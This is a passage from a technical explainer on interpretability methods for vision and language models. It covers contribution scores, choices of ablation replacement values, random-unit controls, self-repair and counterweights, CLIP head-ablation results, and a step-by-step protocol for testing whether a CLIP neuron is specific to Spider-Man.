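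Contributions can also reveal an unwanted influence. Dreyer and colleagues studied a classifier that uses a medical version of CLIP to tell melanoma from other skin conditions. Two features for red or pink colouring contributed an average of 4.9% and 2.8% to its output for non-melanoma. When the team added red to the pictures, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other conditions. They then trained a new classifier with random variation along the direction of one of the red features, and adding red lowered its accuracy on melanomas by only 5.1 points. The edits confirm that the colour affects the classifier's decisions, and the retraining links this effect to a direction found using the contribution scores.

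The place where a unit fires can be misleading. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traced which patches cause a CLIP feature to activate and found that they were often not the patches where it was most active, because attention had already mixed information from across the picture. One feature that looked like an open-mouth detector also needed eyes and a nose to activate, so "roaring face" was a better label.

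### Evidence from other models

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compared activations with contributions throughout a ResNet-50 image classifier, not CLIP. They calculated how much each channel contributed to the classifier's top choice for each of 50,000 images. In every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were.

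Activations in this network can't be negative, but contributions can, so a very active channel may be lowering the score for the chosen class. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others. Such a channel could be active all over a picture and have almost no net effect. Positive and negative contributions were less closely linked in later layers. When the team looked for channels to remove to stop the classifier recognising a particular class, they found a smaller set using patterns in the contributions than using patterns in the activations.

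In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a negative activation can also support a prediction. Their method learns to place a vision model's units in CLIP's embedding space, using both the input images and the model's predictions. Including the predictions could help when the model makes a mistake, because a label based only on the image can't explain the wrong answer. Researchers would still need to test the labels by intervention.

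A unit's effect may also vary between inputs that activate it equally. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) raises this problem for language models, where earlier studies found that increasing a feature sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. It proposes checking whether a feature's effects point in a few consistent directions or are widely scattered. Averaging a unit's contributions over many images could hide this variation. A taxi neuron that raises the score for "taxi" by 0.01 on every taxi photograph has the same average as one that raises it by 0.03 on half of them and lowers it by 0.01 on the rest. Plotting the contributions for individual images helps to distinguish the two cases.

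## When does an ablation support a claim about a unit?

If a researcher switches off a neuron labelled "taxi" and CLIP's accuracy on taxi photographs falls from 90% to 80%, the label might be right. But the same drop could occur if the neuron responds to anything yellow, or if switching it off disrupted CLIP so broadly that accuracy on dogs and bridges also fell by ten points. If accuracy stays at 90%, the neuron might still contribute to recognising taxis. Redundancy or self-repair might hide its contribution, or CLIP might have scored its chosen answers so far above the alternatives that losing some evidence changed none of them.

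### What to put in the unit's place

Suppose the neuron's activation averages 10 on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and is 12 on one photograph of a taxi. Each increase of 1 in activation adds 0.005 to the score for "taxi".

| Replacement | New activation | Distance from average | Fall in the "taxi" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 20 standard deviations | 0.060 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 0.010 |
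| Value from another image | 10.4 | 0.8 standard deviations | 0.008 |

Setting the neuron to zero does six times as much damage as setting it to its mean, but five-sixths of the damage from zeroing comes from removing a constant that the neuron adds for every image. Zeroing also gives the later layers a value that they never received in training.

Zero is a more natural ablation value for SAE features and for neurons that follow a ReLU, since many of these are off on most images. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average in the convolutional networks it tested.

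*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the reference images. The result therefore depends on which images are chosen. If they all showed taxis, the taxi neuron's average would be about 12, and the ablation would change almost nothing.

Resampling uses values that the model really produces, but it brings in information about the wrong image. It also tends to make a bigger change. If *a* and *a′* are activations on two unrelated images, and the activations have mean μ and variance σ², then

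$$\mathbb{E}[(a'-a)^2]=2\sigma^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[(\mu-a)^2]=\sigma^2$$

so the typical change is √2, or about 1.4, times as large. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, compared the two methods on the 12 blocks of an image classifier. Resampling did significantly more damage than the mean in seven blocks and significantly less in none.

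*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes another option, which is to search for the constant replacement that harms the model least. No single replacement is right for every purpose, so it is sensible to repeat the main test with a different replacement, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does for language models.

### Five controls

An ablation needs to be compared with ablations of matched random units, because removing any large enough group of units does some damage and some layers are more fragile than others. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), removing a selected group of attention heads from a small language model lowered accuracy on one task by 38 points. Removing each of ten random groups from the same layers lowered it by 21 points on average, but the results ranged from a 73-point drop to a 1-point rise. Comparison with only one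 random group could therefore have made the selected heads look either crucial or unimportant.

The random units should also be about as active as the chosen ones, because removing a unit that rarely fires will show little effect. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of audio-language models, drew 20 random sets of neurons with the same number in each layer. For the eight sets with the largest effects, it drew another 20 that also matched how often and how strongly the neurons were active.

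Kousar and Zia use a stricter control. They calculate how mean ablation would change a block's output, then shuffle that change among the output's entries. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but no longer matches what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision classifier, real and shuffled changes lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, with an average difference of about 0.02 points. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, their effects differed significantly in seven of twelve layers. For a single CLIP neuron, the equivalent would be to shuffle the entries of the vector it adds to the running total.

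If each of 144 heads is ablated on one set of images, the head whose ablation does the most damage ranks first partly by luck, so its effect should be measured again on new images.

**The measure should be continuous and should not saturate.** Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes. Log-probability is more sensitive, but it flattens out when the model is nearly certain. If the right caption leads its only rival by 10 on CLIP's scaled scores and an ablation cuts the lead to 7, the log-probability falls by only 0.0009. The lead falls by 3, so it is a better measure here.

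Removing a taxi neuron should impair recognition of taxis more than recognition of unrelated concepts, such as dogs. A test with only two classes can't establish this, because anything that pushes the model towards one class pushes it away from the other. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* therefore recommends comparisons with classes outside the pair.

Units that seem unimportant when removed one at a time may matter a great deal together. When Kousar and Zia removed the smallest MambaVision model's six attention blocks separately, the losses added up to about 3 points. When they removed all six together, the loss was 20.6 points. Shuffled changes to the same six blocks, arranged to keep the alignment between them, caused a loss of only 7.8 points, so size and alignment don't explain most of the 20.6-point loss.

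### Five heads out of 144

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) uses most of these controls in a small study of GPT-2, a language model with 144 attention heads. Huang removed each head in turn while the model did a copying task. The model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth.

The most serious error was in an existing program that zeroed the wrong values when ablating a head in GPT-2. The model places its heads' outputs side by side and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The program zeroed a head-sized slice of the result after this mixing, which removed parts of many heads instead of all of one. The effects it measured had almost no correlation (0.057) with those of a correct ablation, and the five most important heads under each method did not overlap. The same mistake is possible in CLIP's vision transformers.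 For an MLP neuron, the equivalent mistake is to zero an entry of the block's output instead of the neuron's activation in the middle of the block.

Accuracy was also a poor measure because GPT-2 scored 99.5% on copying and 0% on the comparison task, simple addition. Huang therefore used log-probability.

Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples and tested them on another 100. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts a typical probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an average effect as the selected five, which gives *p* = 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 draws allow.

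But removing these five heads also lowered the log-probability of the right answers on addition problems, by about 0.27. The drop was 0.139 larger for copying, and a comparison with random sets of heads gave *p* = 0.078. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the difference was 0.056 (*p* = 0.274). The heads matter for copying, but the evidence doesn't show that they are specific to it. Four of them are in the first two layers, where they may supply information that many tasks need.

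Addition isn't an ideal comparison, because GPT-2 can't do it and the test measured only how unlikely the right answers became. A task the model does moderately well would be more informative. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, the selected heads did pass the specificity test (*p* = 0.001). Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the damage in both models may come from unnatural activations.

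### Is self-repair really repair?

A small drop after an ablation may be due to self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing a layer of a language model caused changes in later layers that offset much of the effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute this view. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in one detail. In each model, they found one or two core neurons that accounted for more than half of the total effect on the answer. They moved the activation of these neurons step by step from its value on one statement towards its value on the other, instead of just deleting the neurons.

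They express any replacement value *v* as a dose,

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

where *m* is the midpoint of the two activations and Δ is the second activation minus the first. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, and −1 gives it the value from the other statement. The same formula works for the taxi neuron. If its activation is 12 on the taxi photograph and 10 on a copy with a van in the taxi's place, then *m* is 11 and Δ is −2. Mean ablation is a dose of −1, the same as swapping in the value for the van. Zero ablation is a dose of −11, far beyond anything the swap would produce.

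For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component *r* followed roughly a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components *counterweights*. A counterweight's contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and many counterweights already oppose the correct answer in the intact model. Removing the core neuron reduces this opposition, which looks like repair.

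This undermines one explanation of self-repair, but not the warning about small drops. Suppose that removing a neuron lowers a score by 2. If the neuron directly adds 5 and a counterweight cancels 3 of that whenever the neuron is active, the neuron's net effect is 2. If a backup neuron instead adds 3 only after the removal, the intact model depended on the first neuron for all 5. An ordinary ablation gives the same result in both cases. Lowering the activation gradually could distinguish them, because a counterweight should respond in proportion from the start, while a backup might do nothing until the signal is nearly gone.

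The evidence covers one kind of question in four language models, plus a known circuit in GPT-2, where seven of ten heads followed the law. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their outputs favour or suppress words related to truth, so the share of counterweights could be different elsewhere. An earlier study, *Copy Suppression* (2023), found that one mechanism of this kind explained 39% of self-repair in one setting, so other mechanisms may contribute too. For CLIP, Ahmad and colleagues' results make cancellation a more plausible reason why removing only a layer's second-order effects did more damage than removing all its effects, but only a graded test on CLIP could confirm it.

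### Removing background heads from CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues raised CLIP ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 48% to 73% by ablating its "location" heads. They chose these heads by labelling each head by hand from its TEXTSPAN captions. The labelling didn't require any Waterbirds results, so selection was separate from testing, although another person might have labelled some heads differently.

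Comparing these heads with the best of five random sets of ten made the test stricter, but five sets are few. If the location heads were no better than random ones, they would still have a one-in-six chance of beating all five. The layers the random heads came from also matter. If the team drew them from all 384 heads, on average fewer than two in each set would come from the last four layers, which supply nearly all the direct effect.

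Waterbirds has only two classes, so accuracy on the worst group could improve just because the ablation made CLIP more likely to predict "landbird" overall. To help check this, the table gives accuracy (%) for all four groups before and after the ablation.

| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Water birds on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
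| Land birds on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Land birds on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

In all three models, both groups with misleading backgrounds improved. A simple shift towards one class would have helped one group and hurt the other, so this is good evidence that the ablation reduced CLIP's reliance on backgrounds. In ViT-H/14, the worst group gained only 6 points, while the best random set produced no gain.

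Later work supports the result but finds a smaller effect. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) replaced the hand labelling with a score, picked the ten components most associated with location but not with birds, and improved worst-group accuracy in every model it tested. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, repeated the TEXTSPAN ablation on ViT-L/14 and measured a rise from 44.5% to 61.8%. On CounterAnimal, another dataset with misleading backgrounds, the same ablation lowered ViT-L/14's accuracy from 66.1% to 62.5%, so the heads evidently carry information that is sometimes useful.

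Yeo and colleagues also developed their own way to find the heads, which compares CLIP's mistakes with its correct answers on labelled validation images. The heads behind the mistakes seemed to link the background to the type of bird, and they were not the ones that mattered most for recognising the background itself. An improvement on Waterbirds therefore can't show that a head's label should be "location" rather than "birds and where they live".

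### Removing single heads to improve retrieval

In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed 144 attention heads, one at a time, from a Chinese version of CLIP ViT-B. They measured how well the model found images from captions, averaging its recall over the top one, five and ten results. Removing one head in the last layer raised this average from 79.9% to 81.1%.

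This gain is the best of 144 attempts, and the team ranked the heads and measured it on the same validation images. Removing any one of 63 heads appeared to help, but for 49 of them the gain was 0.3 points or less. Some of those gains are probably noise.

A second experiment gives an idea of how much. Removing all the apparently harmful heads together raised recall by 2.6 points on the validation images but by 1.5 on the test images. More than half the gain remained on new images, but the validation figure was too optimistic. The experiment compared the altered model only with the intact one, not with models missing random heads. Removing random heads would probably have given worse results, since removing some heads lowered recall by up to 3.7 points. But that comparison wouldn't tell us whether the head with the 1.2-point gain is special, which we could learn by testing that head on new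 images.

The method also doesn't fully remove a head. It multiplies the head's attention to image patches by 0.1, then rescales all the head's attention weights so they add up to 1. If 80% of the class token's attention originally went to the patches, about 29% still does.

Removing heads can improve results on some images and worsen them on others, so a gain doesn't show that a head is harmful in general. Lin and colleagues searched for the best set of heads to remove from English CLIP. Removing the set they chose improved retrieval of natural images but lowered average recall on pictures of code, calculations and Chinese text from 17.1% to 14.6%.

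### Testing the Spider-Man neuron

Here is one way to test the claim that the RN50x4 CLIP model depends on neuron 244 to tell Spider-Man from other characters. The numbers below are reasonable choices, not established standards, and the researcher should write them down before starting.

1. **Collect images.** Use 600 pictures of Spider-Man without his written name, and 600 for each of 20 other concepts, including Batman, spiders, comic books and taxis. Put related copies together, then use half of each set for preparation and half for the final test.
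2. **Choose the measure.** For each picture, take CLIP's scaled score for the right caption minus its average score for the other 20 captions. Call this the lead.
3. **Ablate.** After the ReLU and before attention pooling, replace the neuron's activation at each position with its average there on ordinary images. First put the neuron's own values back in and confirm that the output doesn't change. Repeat the test with zero and with values from random images.
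4. **Match.** Using the preparation images, find the 99 other neurons in the layer whose firing rate and average activation on Spider-Man pictures are closest to those of neuron 244. Ablate each of them in the same way.
5. **Check other concepts.** Let $E_c$ be the average fall in the lead for concept *c* when neuron 244 is ablated. Then calculate

$$S=E_{\text{Spider-Man}}-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}E_k$$

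6. **Remove possible substitutes.** On the preparation images, find the nine other neurons whose removal most lowers the lead for Spider-Man. On the test images, remove these nine, then all ten, and record how much difference neuron 244 makes.

The claim passes if, on the test images, the lead for Spider-Man falls by at least 0.5, neuron 244 ranks in the top five of the 100 neurons, and the 95% interval for *S* is above zero. A fall of 0.5 divides the odds of Spider-Man against a typical rival by about 1.6. If neuron 244 were no different from its matches, it would reach the top five 5% of the time. The researcher should also report each $E_k$, because an average could hide a large effect on spiders or Batman. If the lead for spiders falls as much as the lead for Spider-Man, "Spider-Man" is too narrow a label for what the neuron contributes.

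The ablation refutes the claim if the whole 95% interval for the fall in Spider-Man's lead is below 0.5, even if the neuron fires on every picture of him. Step 6 helps to explain why. If removing neuron 244 matters much more once the other nine are removed, CLIP has substitutes for it. If removing it still makes almost no difference, this test gives no reason to think that CLIP uses the neuron to recognise Spider-Man.
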